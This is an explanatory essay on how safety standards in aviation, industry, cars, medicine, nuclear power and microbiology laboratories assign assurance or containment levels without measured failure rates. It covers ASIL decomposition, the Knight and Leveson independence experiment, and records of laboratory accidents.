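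Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests here: one with all three conditions true, and three that each have a different condition false. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions. The program would still pass the single test for statement coverage and a second test with the thrust levers forward. But in the MC/DC test with spinning wheels and no weight on them, it would raise the spoilers and expose the mistake. Testing every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions joined by "and", MC/DC needs 11 tests and testing every combination would take 1,024.

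Rushby explains that MC/DC has uses besides thorough testing. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branches. Measuring coverage this way also reveals code that no requirement calls for. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so an applicant who proposed a substitute for MC/DC could provide for thorough testing and miss the others.

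Someone must also check that the developer has met the objectives. The FAA delegates much of this work to company engineers it approves, who review the project at set stages. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, although these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

### How could more checking mean a lower failure rate?

The allowable failure rate for a catastrophic condition is a hundredth of the rate for a hazardous one. DO-178 doesn't explain why two more objectives and twelve more independent checks should make software a hundred times less likely to fail, and the reason isn't obvious. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a presentation by the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, notes that the earlier version of the standard had "no explicit rationale for leveling".

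Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that DO-178C implies. In many places, they found no reason in the standard or its companion volume of explanations why a group of objectives should be enough. For Level D requirements, they could write only that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is enough for Level D software, which restates the rule.

Rushby offers an explanation based on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. The extra work makes it more likely that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never have a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger claim than correctness. A program that follows its written requirements exactly is correct, but if the requirements overlooked an aircraft bouncing on landing, it isn't perfect. For a system that acts on demand, and with several technical steps omitted, the relationship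 is

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Littlewood's example of a complex safety system with a simple backup follows the same reasoning, which Rushby uses to compare two industries. Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and typically require enough random testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. If they accepted that modest assurance work makes the first factor less than 10⁻¹, testing the second to 10⁻² would support the same claim with about a tenth of the tests. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so their whole claim depends on the first factor.

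This gives the levels a plausible meaning, because Level A software ought to be perfect more often than Level B software. But it doesn't provide the missing numbers, because the probability of perfection is a judgement and DO-178C doesn't assign one to any level. To match a hardware limit of 10⁻⁹ this way, someone would have to put the odds that the software contained no dangerous mistake at almost a billion to one.

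### The European dispute over safety objectives

The relationship between levels and probabilities proved sensitive when European regulators tried to put both in one table. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), the agency had proposed adding the levels to its guidance on safety objectives. The text would have matched catastrophic conditions with Level A, hazardous ones with Level B and so on, with a note that levels and probabilities were not directly correlated. The consultation drew 58 comments from 16 organisations and individuals.

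Airbus agreed that the rigour of development should match the severity of the possible failure, but it considered assigning a level to be a method of showing compliance, not a safety objective. It called the idea of treating it as an objective "brand new and not accepted by Airbus". EASA replied that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A, which the applicant has to meet.

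Other manufacturers had different objections. Thales feared that readers would think the table banned recognised ways of combining components with lower levels. Textron argued that because the regulation doesn't mention development errors, EASA should amend it before adding them to the guidance. GE Aviation supported linking levels to severity, but didn't want the approach to spread to simple mechanical systems, for which traditional methods had worked well.

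A commenter from the University of York strongly supported EASA and described the confusion that the agency hoped to remove. The commenter said that many organisations read the rule as a single numerical target. When they find that they also have to do development assurance, they try to convert the assurance level into a probability to see how much of the target it meets. The commenter called this "theoretically and practically incorrect" and added that nobody should produce a combined probability from the two kinds of work. Boeing considered the proposed note true but confusing, because the table linked both the levels and the probabilities to severity. It suggested wording to explain that both can depend on severity without being convertible into each other.

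EASA said the proposal had become too controversial for a routine update and withdrew the disputed text, including the new row in the table. It did not concede that its interpretation was wrong. In the part on methods of compliance, it kept a sentence drafted by Airbus and Thales saying that the level should be commensurate with severity.

The confusion is easy to find elsewhere. Rapita's table of levels, for example, lists a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ next to Level A. That figure is the limit for the failure condition, and no one has measured the software against it, but a reader could easily conclude that Level A software has been shown to fail less than once in a billion hours.

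The York commenter's warning also matters for apportionment. The actual rate of unwanted spoiler deployment is the rate from random hardware failures plus the rate from mistakes. Engineers can show that the hardware rate is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Level A gives them reason to believe that the rate from mistakes is small, but it doesn't give them a number to add.

### The two halves of IEC 61508

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has both kinds of requirement under one label, the safety integrity level (SIL). The analyst starts with a hazard in a plant or machine and works out how much a safety function must reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. The slides Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*,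 prepared for students in Norway give the bands that convert this figure to a SIL:

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The shutdown system needs SIL 3. The engineers must show by calculation that random hardware failures stay within the band for that level, and they must also follow rules on the hardware's architecture. They choose software techniques from checklists that cover specification, design, programming language and testing. The options include mathematically precise specifications, modular design and formal verification. A third set of measures deals with other systematic failures, such as mistakes in installation or maintenance. The system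 qualifies for SIL 3 only if it meets that level's requirements in all three categories.

The hardware figure is a good approximation of the total if the second and third sets of requirements make systematic failures negligible, as intended, but the calculation cannot show whether they do.

Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, says the numerical bands serve to determine how rigorous software development must be, because no one can show that software meets the rates for continuous operation. Assigning a band to software therefore doesn't mean that anyone has demonstrated that failure rate. SIL 1 calls for sound basic practice, such as documented decisions, thorough checking and independent assessment, and each higher level adds to this. The choice of practices for each level reflects value judgements about what would support a reasonable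 claim. Following them carefully doesn't guarantee that the software achieves the target rate, or allow the developer to prove that it does.

Redmill represents the process as a bow tie. A large amount of information about hazards narrows to a single digit in the middle, which then expands into a long list of development practices. Much of the information is lost in the narrowing. The programmers receive a 3 but are not told whether the original analysis allowed one failure in 2,000 demands or one in 9,000.

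The standard also grades components by *systematic capability*, which Ladkin, in a message quoted by Olwen (2020), describes as a non-numerical measure of whether a component is suitable for a function with a given SIL. For example, a SIL 3 function can use a component with capability 3 but not one with capability 2. Developers can claim a higher grade if they have used more of the listed techniques. Ladkin thinks the general idea is sensible but the assessment is too much like ticking boxes, because it covers whether developers used a technique but not how or why.

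Earlier British schemes were more cautious about numbers. Redmill describes the motor industry's MISRA guidelines of 1994, which set levels by how hard the car would be to control after a failure. The guidelines gave each level an acceptable failure rate in words, such as "very remote", because nobody could confidently measure such low rates for software. The defence standard 00-56 (1996) limited the reliability that engineers could claim at each level. They could claim no better than "remote" for a SIL 4 function, however reliable they believed it to be. If the tolerable risk required "improbable", they had to add a second function.

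### Medical and nuclear software

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, avoided the need for a failure rate by requiring manufacturers to assume that any software failure that could lead to a hazard had a 100 per cent probability. The software's safety class then depended on the possible harm: A for no injury, B for a non-serious injury and C for death or serious injury. A manufacturer couldn't move an infusion pump's software out of class C by claiming that it was unlikely to fail, but could lower it by one class if a hardware safeguard, such as a mechanical limit on the flow, reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

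The 2015 amendment kept the assumption for classification but changed how safeguards count. Manufacturers now consider all risk controls outside the software system, including non-hardware ones, before they assign the class. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software belongs in class A, even if, without those controls, its failure could kill someone. The assumption is meant as a rule for choosing the class, not as an estimate of how often medical software fails. It makes manufacturers look for protection outside the software, where they may have better evidence.

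The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, asks for two kinds of evidence when safety depends on software. The first is *production excellence*, which requires the supplier to show good practice from specification to commissioning, including quality assurance and a comprehensive test programme. The second is *independent confidence-building measures*, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product and how it was made and tested. If production excellence has weaknesses, the regulator expects the operator to compensate with further work aimed at them.

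Production excellence resembles the development practices in DO-178C and IEC 61508. The independent measures can include statistical testing of the finished software, as at Sizewell B. British nuclear practice therefore still gives software a numerical reliability target, modest enough to test, and relies on other equipment for the rest of the protection. Aviation has less scope to do this because an aircraft in flight needs its control software to keep working until it lands, whereas a reactor can shut down and stay shut down.

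### What remains of apportionment

Assurance levels preserve a useful feature of risk shares by setting stricter requirements for software that could do more harm. A regulator can apply this rule without knowing any failure rate, because it is usually easier to say what would happen if the spoilers rose in flight than how often a programming mistake would raise them. It is also easy to check whether the levels follow the rule. If two functions could both destroy the aircraft, but one has Level A software and the other Level C, somebody has to justify the difference.

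An analyst can add up the rates of a hundred hardware failure conditions, but can't calculate a combined failure rate for a hundred programs from their assurance levels. The levels also don't show how many Level B programs are as risky as one at Level A, so the analyst can't work out whether extra rigour in one program makes up for less in another.

Severity also doesn't account for how many sources of risk there are or how much people use them. Software whose failure would be catastrophic starts from Level A whether the aircraft has five such programs or fifty, and whether the manufacturer sells ten aircraft or ten thousand. Rushby reports that the amount of flight software has historically doubled every two years. He argues that if the number of mistakes per line stays constant for a given level of assurance, the number of dangerous conditions caused by software should grow at the same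 exponential rate. This could happen even if every program met its level. The software might still make flying safer by replacing something worse, but the levels don't measure overall safety.

IEC 61508 keeps more of the original calculation, since each SIL is derived from a tolerable rate for a particular hazard. But that rate is usually set separately for each hazard, and for software it is used only to select the list of techniques.

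### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning breaks the chain of evidence from requirements to code that assurance levels depend on. Developers train a neural network to recognise runways by showing it examples, and the result is a large set of numerical weights instead of rules written by the developers. The code that runs the network may be short and perform the same multiplications for every image, so a few tests could achieve full structural coverage without showing whether the network can recognise a runway in fog. The individual weights also have no detailed requirements to satisfy. A developer could therefore meet many of the Level A objectives for the code and still learn little about how reliably the network recognises runways.

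The FAA's 2024 circular on system safety refers applicants to standards for software, electronic hardware and whole systems, but lists none specific to machine learning. The agency's separate roadmap on AI safety assurance, published the same year, distinguishes systems that finish training before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, which are harder to certify because they change after approval.

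EASA has gone into more detail. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work with them, and proposes *learning assurance* as a counterpart to development assurance. Developers would have to justify their choice of data, control the training process and provide evidence that the model performs well on inputs it hasn't seen. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has also been working on a development standard for machine learning since 2019.

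Learning assurance reintroduces measurement, because developers can count a network's errors on test images. An error rate of one in 10,000 images is measurable, but it is far from 10⁻⁹ per hour. It also applies only to conditions that resemble the test data. Engineers still have to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause, for example by having a simpler, conventional program check the network's output.

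## How can assurance levels be divided among the parts of a system?

When a conventional program checks a neural network's output, the aircraft is in danger only if the network gives a wrong answer and the checker misses it. Each higher assurance level costs more, so the manufacturer would like to develop at least one of the two less rigorously than the whole function requires. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial control limit how far each part's level may fall below the level the whole function needs. Applying these rules is close to apportionment, but it divides a grade of rigour instead of a probability.

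The rules depend on which combinations of failures cause the accident. Engineers use a fault tree to find the *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations that cause the accident only if every failure in them happens. A part whose failure can cause the accident by itself forms a cut set of one and takes the full assurance level. If the accident needs two or more failures, the parts involved can share the requirement.

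### A braking system under three standards

*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* (Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, 2013) describes an electric car with both friction brakes and in-wheel motors that slow the car by turning its motion into electricity. Suppose, as a simplification, that each kind of brake has its own controller and power supply and can stop the car without the other, so the car loses all braking only if both fail. Suppose also that aircraft and industrial machines use the same arrangement, and that a total loss of braking calls for the strictest assurance level in each industry.

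The usual guidance for aircraft is ARP4754A, published by the standards body SAE. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, by Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, describes its two options. If the whole function needs Level A, the manufacturer can develop one channel to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or develop both to Level B. Under either option, a third channel must be at least Level C. These options come from revision A, and the training company AFuzion, in *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, lists changes to how levels are assigned among the updates in revision B.

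For cars, ISO 26262 assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to each hazard according to how severe it is, how often the car is in a situation where it matters and how well the driver could control it. A manufacturer can split ASIL D between two independent channels as B and B, C and A, or D and QM. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition. QM, short for quality management, means ordinary quality controls with no special safety requirements.

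IEC 61508 grades each component by its systematic capability, meaning its suitability for functions at a given SIL. According to the paraphrase by the consultancy Kenexis in *systematic safety integrity what you need to know*, two elements of capability N can together claim capability N + 1 if a design mistake in one causes an accident only in combination with a mistake in the other. A SIL 4 braking function therefore needs two channels of capability 3. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, adds that the gain is never more than one level, however many elements the designer combines, and that it is added to the lowest capability among them.

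| | Aircraft (ARP4754A) | Cars (ISO 26262) | Industry (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the whole braking function | A | D | 4 |
| Two channels, equal levels | B + B | B + B | 3 + 3 |
| Two channels, unequal levels | A + C | C + A or D + QM | No gain from the weaker channel |
| Lowest levels for four channels | A + C + C + C or B + B + C + C | Several, including A + A + A + A | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 |

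The letters hide a difference. In aviation, B is one step below the top, whereas in the car industry it is two steps below. (The car industry's A is its lowest graded level and aviation's A is its highest.)

All three rules apply only if the channels are independent, so two controllers running the same software would not qualify for a reduction. For automotive systems, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that requirements keep their original ASIL if the designer cannot assign them to sufficiently independent parts. For aircraft, *DALculus* (Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, 2011) gives the example of a fuel gauge. A purpose-built electromechanical dial and an LCD screen driven by a general-purpose computer would count as independent, but two LCD screens might not.

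Assigning lower levels to the parts does not relax the numerical limits on hardware. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing ISO 26262, explain in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that decomposition concerns systematic failures and was never meant to lower the requirements for random ones. They also report that companies have applied it in different ways, some of them inconsistent with the standard's intent.

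### Adding levels and multiplying probabilities

The automotive rule can be written as a sum. Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018), in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, score QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. If a hazard has score S, and the parts in one of its minimal cut sets have scores s₁ to sₙ, the division is valid when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ S

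For the brakes, S is 4, and the permitted pairs are 2 + 2, 3 + 1 and 4 + 0.

Adding the scores works like adding the logarithms of independent probabilities, which multiplies the probabilities. Suppose that a part with score s failed with probability 10⁻ˢ. A part at ASIL B would fail with probability 10⁻², and two independent ones would fail together with probability 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, the figure for ASIL D. The split into C and A gives the same result, 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹. A QM part would have a failure probability of 1, so the designer gets no credit for it, much as the medical software standard assumes that software will fail. The powers of ten are only an illustration, and powers of two or of fifty would fit the rule equally well.

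The other two standards use different arithmetic to combine levels. If levels measured failure rates, probability theory would determine the rule for combining them, and every industry would have to use that rule.

In IEC 61508, each SIL corresponds to a factor of ten in the hardware figures. Two independent elements that each fail on one demand in 100, the upper limit for SIL 2, would fail together on one in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4. But the rule for systematic capability allows only 3 for two elements of capability 2. The rule can be interpreted as an assumption that the second element, however good it is, will fail one time in ten when the first has failed. The gap widens at higher levels, since two elements of capability 3 would reach 6 by multiplication but the rule allows only 4.

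Under the same standard, redundancy can raise the hardware rating more than it can raise the systematic capability. Reeve gives an example with three redundant elements. The best has a hardware rating of SIL 2, and the lowest systematic capability is also 2. The hardware rule adds a level for each failure that the group can survive, so it allows SIL 4 (2 + 2). The systematic rule allows only SIL 3 (2 + 1), and the lower result applies. The difference makes sense because spare hardware protects better against wear than against a mistake that the designers of all three elements may have made.

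In another of Reeve's examples, three redundant elements have capabilities of 3, 2 and 3, and the group can claim 3. Without the weakest element, the other two could claim 4. An extra independent backup can hardly make the brakes less safe, and an engineer could presumably leave the weakest element out of the claim. But a rule based on measured failure rates would not lower the claim when an independent backup is added.

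ARP4754A doesn't add scores, but its rule is stricter than the automotive one. If Level A is scored as 4 and Level E as 0, as Sorokos and colleagues do, both options for a two-channel function that needs Level A total 6, whereas the automotive rule would accept 4. The hardware limits for each severity show how cautious this is, although they are not failure rates for the software. If Level C software met the corresponding limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, two independent Level C channels would both fail on a one-hour flight with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. That is within the 10⁻⁹ limit for Level A, but ARP4754A does not allow two Level C channels. Sorokos and colleagues attribute the stricter rule to the severity of aircraft accidents.

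With an equal split between two channels, aviation and industrial control let each channel drop one level, while the car industry lets each drop two. The difference is larger with four channels. A car maker can in principle build an ASIL D function from four independent ASIL A parts, while four industrial elements of capability 1 together count only as capability 2. Each rule reflects a committee's judgement about how much to trust independence, so none is plainly wrong. But the sums are conventions, and satisfying one does not show that the system fails at any particular rate.

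The rules also account for only part of probability arithmetic: they reflect how probabilities multiply when failures must happen together, but not how they add up when the same accident has alternative causes. Parker and colleagues analysed a complete four-wheel version of the car's braking system and found 6,727 minimal cut sets for the loss of all braking. A numerical apportionment would have to divide the target among them, so each would get a smaller share as the list grew. Under the ASIL rule, every cut set has to reach a score of 4, however many there are. On the imaginary scale above, each of ten equally likely cut sets would need one extra point to keep the total probability the same, but the rule does not add it. This gap exists even when a single manufacturer designs the whole system and can list all the causes.

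### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The case for lower levels is strongest when different teams write the programs for the two channels. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Butler and Finelli (1991) summarise it in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their argument about testing. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on the same one million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them.

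If the failures had been independent, two versions with that failure rate would both have failed on about one input in two million (0.0007² ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁷). There are 351 ways to pick two versions out of 27, so Knight and Leveson could have expected at most about 170 cases in which a pair failed on the same input. They found far more, and rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

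A plausible explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Programmers who never meet can still misread the same sentence in a specification or forget the same unusual case. Butler and Finelli contrast software with hardware, where separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding give engineers physical reasons to expect two circuits to fail independently. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and engineers have no equivalent way to isolate one programmer's reasoning from another's.

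Assuming that versions fail independently can greatly change the calculated result. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that vote on each output, so the system fails if two are wrong at once. Each version fails on one input in a million and handles one input a second. If the versions are independent, the probability of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

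Critics disputed the experiment's credibility, and Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to these 27 programs.

Butler and Finelli's own reservation applies to every experiment of this type. Researchers can study coincident failures only if the programs fail often enough for some to occur during the test. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 33 million hours. Even if the true rate were more than three times as high, at once in ten million hours, the test would have to last over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of detecting a coincident failure. An experiment can therefore disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but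 can't confirm it for the very reliable ones that the standards are meant to produce.

Knight and Leveson showed that programs failed together more often than independence predicts, but a pair could still be much safer than either program alone. Their result favours giving a designer limited credit for a second program, though it doesn't determine how much. The IEC 61508 rule would still be reasonable if the second element failed one time in ten after the first had failed. The automotive sum is close to what full independence would justify, so it relies more on the separate analysis in which engineers look for causes that could affect both channels. That analysis can find a shared power supply, a shared component or an ambiguous requirement, but it is much less likely to find a mistake that two separate teams will both make.

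### Finding the cheapest permitted division

A real system has many cut sets, and most parts belong to several of them, so lowering the level of one part may require raising the level of another. Azevedo and colleagues extended HiP-HOPS, a program that builds fault trees from a system model, so that it could explore the permitted divisions. They used a simplified model that included the brakes of only one wheel, and gave ASIL D to a complete loss of braking and ASIL A to braking by the wrong amount. These two hazards had 30 minimal cut sets between them, and the program found 125 possible allocations.

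The electronic pedal sends two signals, and each can be missing or have the wrong value. Braking is lost if both signals are missing, so the scores of those two failures must add up to at least 4. A wrong value in the first signal is enough to cause the wrong amount of braking, so that failure needs a score of at least 1. A missing first signal combined with a wrong value in the second causes the same hazard, so the scores of those two failures must add up to at least 1. To choose among the solutions, the researchers gave each level a cost: 0 for QM, 10 for A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D. The lowest-cost solution assigns ASIL B to each missing signal, ASIL A to a wrong value in the first and QM to a wrong value in the second, for a total of 50.

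Parker and colleagues applied the method to all four wheels, with six hazards and 11,573 minimal cut sets. They used tabu search, which repeatedly makes the reduction that saves the most money. When every further reduction would break a rule, the search makes the cheapest increase instead and temporarily blocks its reversal, so that it explores other solutions. They could assign a level to each of the system's 24 components, as ISO 26262 intends, or to each of the components' 60 possible failures, which the standard does not explicitly support. The cheapest allocation found cost 1,020 by component and 840 by failure. Assigning levels by failure saves money because it requires less rigour against a component's less dangerous failures, but it works only if a supplier can develop protection against each failure to a different level.

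DALculus, Bieber and colleagues' tool for aircraft, also accounts for the cost of independence, since using two different technologies costs more than using one twice. It first finds the smallest number of pairs of parts that must be independent, and then the levels with the lowest total score. Their example has two sensors, two displays and four data links that connect each sensor to each display. Losing the data on both displays is hazardous, so every part starts at Level B. The tool finds that seven pairs must be independent. If one part in each cut set keeps its level, three parts stay at B and the other five drop to D. If two parts in each cut set drop by one level instead, all eight end up at C, which gives a higher total score. But if the four links use the same communication protocol, they no longer count as independent and must all stay at B.

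For catastrophic conditions, Bieber and colleagues also require at least three mutually independent parts in every cut set. The two-channel brakes would fail this check, although they would be acceptable under both of ARP4754A's options for dividing the levels.

These tools minimise the cost or total rigour of development within a standard's rules. They cannot minimise risk because they contain no software failure rates. They treat all permitted divisions as equally safe, so the choice among them depends on the cost figures. With the automotive costs above, B and B is the cheapest way to divide ASIL D, at 40 compared with 50 for either alternative. In an illustrative aircraft example, Sorokos and colleagues set the costs of Levels A, B and C at 50, 40 and 20, which makes A and C (70) cheaper than B and B (80). The automotive figures assume that the largest jump in cost is from B to C. Azevedo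 and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal, and Parker and colleagues cite a LinkedIn discussion as their source.

The search also removes any safety margin above what the rule requires. Azevedo and colleagues discard an allocation if another compliant one has a lower level for at least one part and no higher level for any part, because they say the extra rigour offers "no benefits". That is reasonable if the scores accurately measure safety, but if they are only conventions, the extra rigour might have compensated for a rule that gives too much credit for independence.

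The cheapest allocation by component assigns ASIL B to the brake parts at one front wheel and one rear wheel, and no special safety requirements to the same parts at the other two wheels. Parker and colleagues left out the cost of proving independence, which they expect to be significant. They present the tool as an aid to engineers' decisions, not an automatic route to compliance.

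## How do biosafety levels assign containment without accident rates?

Accidents in microbiology laboratories usually begin when somebody spills a culture, cuts a finger or misuses a centrifuge, and hardly anyone has recorded how often this happens. Biosafety guidance therefore prescribes containment, meaning the rooms, equipment and practices that keep a microbe away from staff and the public. The traditional scale has four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), and the AI developer Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on them.

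### What each level requires

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out the American biosafety levels in their manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The table condenses material from St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* and a North Dakota State University (NDSU) chart that follows the manual's previous edition. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below it.

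| Level | Typical microbes | Main requirements added |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard good practice, an open bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and enter through cuts, the mouth or splashes to the eyes and nose | Limited access, warning signs, care with sharp objects, safety cabinets for work that causes splashes or airborne droplets |
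| BSL-3 | Microbes that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Cabinets for all open handling, two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculation of exhaust air |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous microbes that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, and sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits |

A safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that filters the air around the work. An inspector can check that the cabinet works and that air flows into the room, but the manual doesn't state how many infections or escapes a laboratory with these features should have. The cabinet and airflow requirements are therefore design-based.

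The choice of level starts with the microbe's *risk group*. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions that American agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) share. Microbes in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease but pose a low risk to the wider community, and Group 4 microbes pose a high risk to both the individual and the community. The classification is based on how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists, and, like aviation's assurance levels, it does not depend on how often anything goes wrong.

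The biosafety level depends on an assessment of the planned work as well as the microbe's risk group, because some procedures expose staff to far more of the microbe than others. When data are missing, the American scheme sometimes defaults to the strictest level, BSL-4. For example, a microbe that closely resembles a BSL-4 microbe in the immune response it provokes stays at BSL-4 until there is enough data to reassign it.

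In the United States, institutions largely decide which containment level to use. The head of the laboratory assesses the work with help from biosafety officers, and an institutional committee reviews many of the experiments. CDC describes its biosafety manual as advisory, but Wolinetz (2024) told the US Senate that laboratories often follow it as seriously as a regulation, partly because the terms of federal research grants include it. Canada is stricter. By law, facilities that handle microbes in Risk Group 2 or above need a licence and must report exposures.

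### One virus in different settings

Containment for the virus that causes COVID-19 depends on the procedure and, according to WHO, differs completely between rapid tests, PCR tests and virus isolation. A rapid test needs no laboratory. For a PCR test, which copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, staff handle patient samples but don't grow the virus, and American laboratories typically work at BSL-2. To isolate the virus, staff infect living cells with it so that it multiplies, which can produce much more infectious material than the original swab contained. This work typically takes place at BSL-3.

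A higher level can also offset a more dangerous version of a microbe. Most research on seasonal influenza takes place at BSL-2. Casagrande (2016) presented a risk assessment by his consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. He concluded that moving work on modified seasonal strains to BSL-3 may compensate for the added risk, mostly because staff get an extra system of respiratory protection.

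Choosing a biosafety level assumes that staff know which microbe they are handling. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes a graduate student in Singapore who caught SARS in August 2003 from West Nile virus samples that also contained the SARS virus. In 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory sent out a culture of a harmless bird flu strain that contained the dangerous H5N1 strain, and only the receiving laboratory noticed.

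### What accident records leave out

Calculating an accident rate for BSL-3 requires knowing how many accidents happened at that level and how much work the laboratories did, but records of both are poor.

In 1949, Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and learned of 1,342 laboratory infections, 39 of them fatal. By 1976, Pike's list had grown to 3,921 cases. But calculating an infection rate also requires knowing how many people were at risk and for how long.

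The same problem affects a more recent scoping review, a broad survey of published evidence, by Blacksell and colleagues (2024). They searched journal articles and media reports for laboratory-acquired infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. According to a summary by Garbuglia and colleagues, the review found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and 69.3 per cent of the incidents involved procedural errors by staff. Of the escapes, 75 per cent involved pathogens from Risk Group 3, 18.8 per cent involved Risk Group 2, and the rest involved Risk Group 4. These percentages fit a total of just 16 escapes, so one more or fewer would change them noticeably.

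The 309 cases over 22 years average about 14 a year worldwide, which is almost certainly too low, since Canada alone had one confirmed and two suspected laboratory infections in 2024. The total also depends on whether researchers count people outside the laboratory. Garbuglia and colleagues link a single outbreak of the bacterium *Brucella* in Lanzhou, China, to expired disinfectant, and health officials there had recorded 10,528 cases from it by November 2020.

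Most countries have no mandatory system for reporting laboratory accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, add that institutions worry about how others will use the information and lack a common definition of what to report. They recommend a reporting system like aviation's. In 1974, an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then created a no-fault system for reporting even minor errors, and accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s. Flying also improved in many other ways over that period, so the reporting system can't explain the whole decline.

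Canada has one of the few national systems for laboratory exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed incidents that affected 132 people, or 67.5 incidents per 1,000 active licences. The average from 2016 to 2023 was 55.5, but the difference is not statistically significant. Human factors, such as a slip or a deliberate shortcut, contributed to 62 per cent of the incidents.

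These figures don't give an accident rate for each level. A licence may cover two people or two hundred, and it doesn't show how many experiments they do. Licences for Risk Group 3 made up 6.7 per cent of the total in 2024, while Risk Group 3 pathogens accounted for 36 per cent of those involved in exposures. A hospital laboratory with ordinary containment can unexpectedly find one of these pathogens in a patient's sample, so the difference doesn't show that BSL-3 laboratories are especially accident-prone. The incident count is also incomplete. Inspectors compare facilities' internal records with the reports they have sent in, but according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, a study of 2016 to 2022, the agency has been unable to establish how much goes unreported.

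A rough infection rate is available for American work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. In 2010, 10,639 workers had approved access. If the number was similar in the other six years, there was about one reported infection for every 6,800 years of approved access. But some of those workers may have handled the pathogens every day and others hardly ever, and the figure combines laboratories at different biosafety levels.

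### What Gryphon could calculate

In 2014, the White House imposed a moratorium on certain experiments that give influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS new or stronger abilities, known as gain-of-function experiments. NIH then hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on the assessment, write that missing data forced them to provide a relative risk instead.

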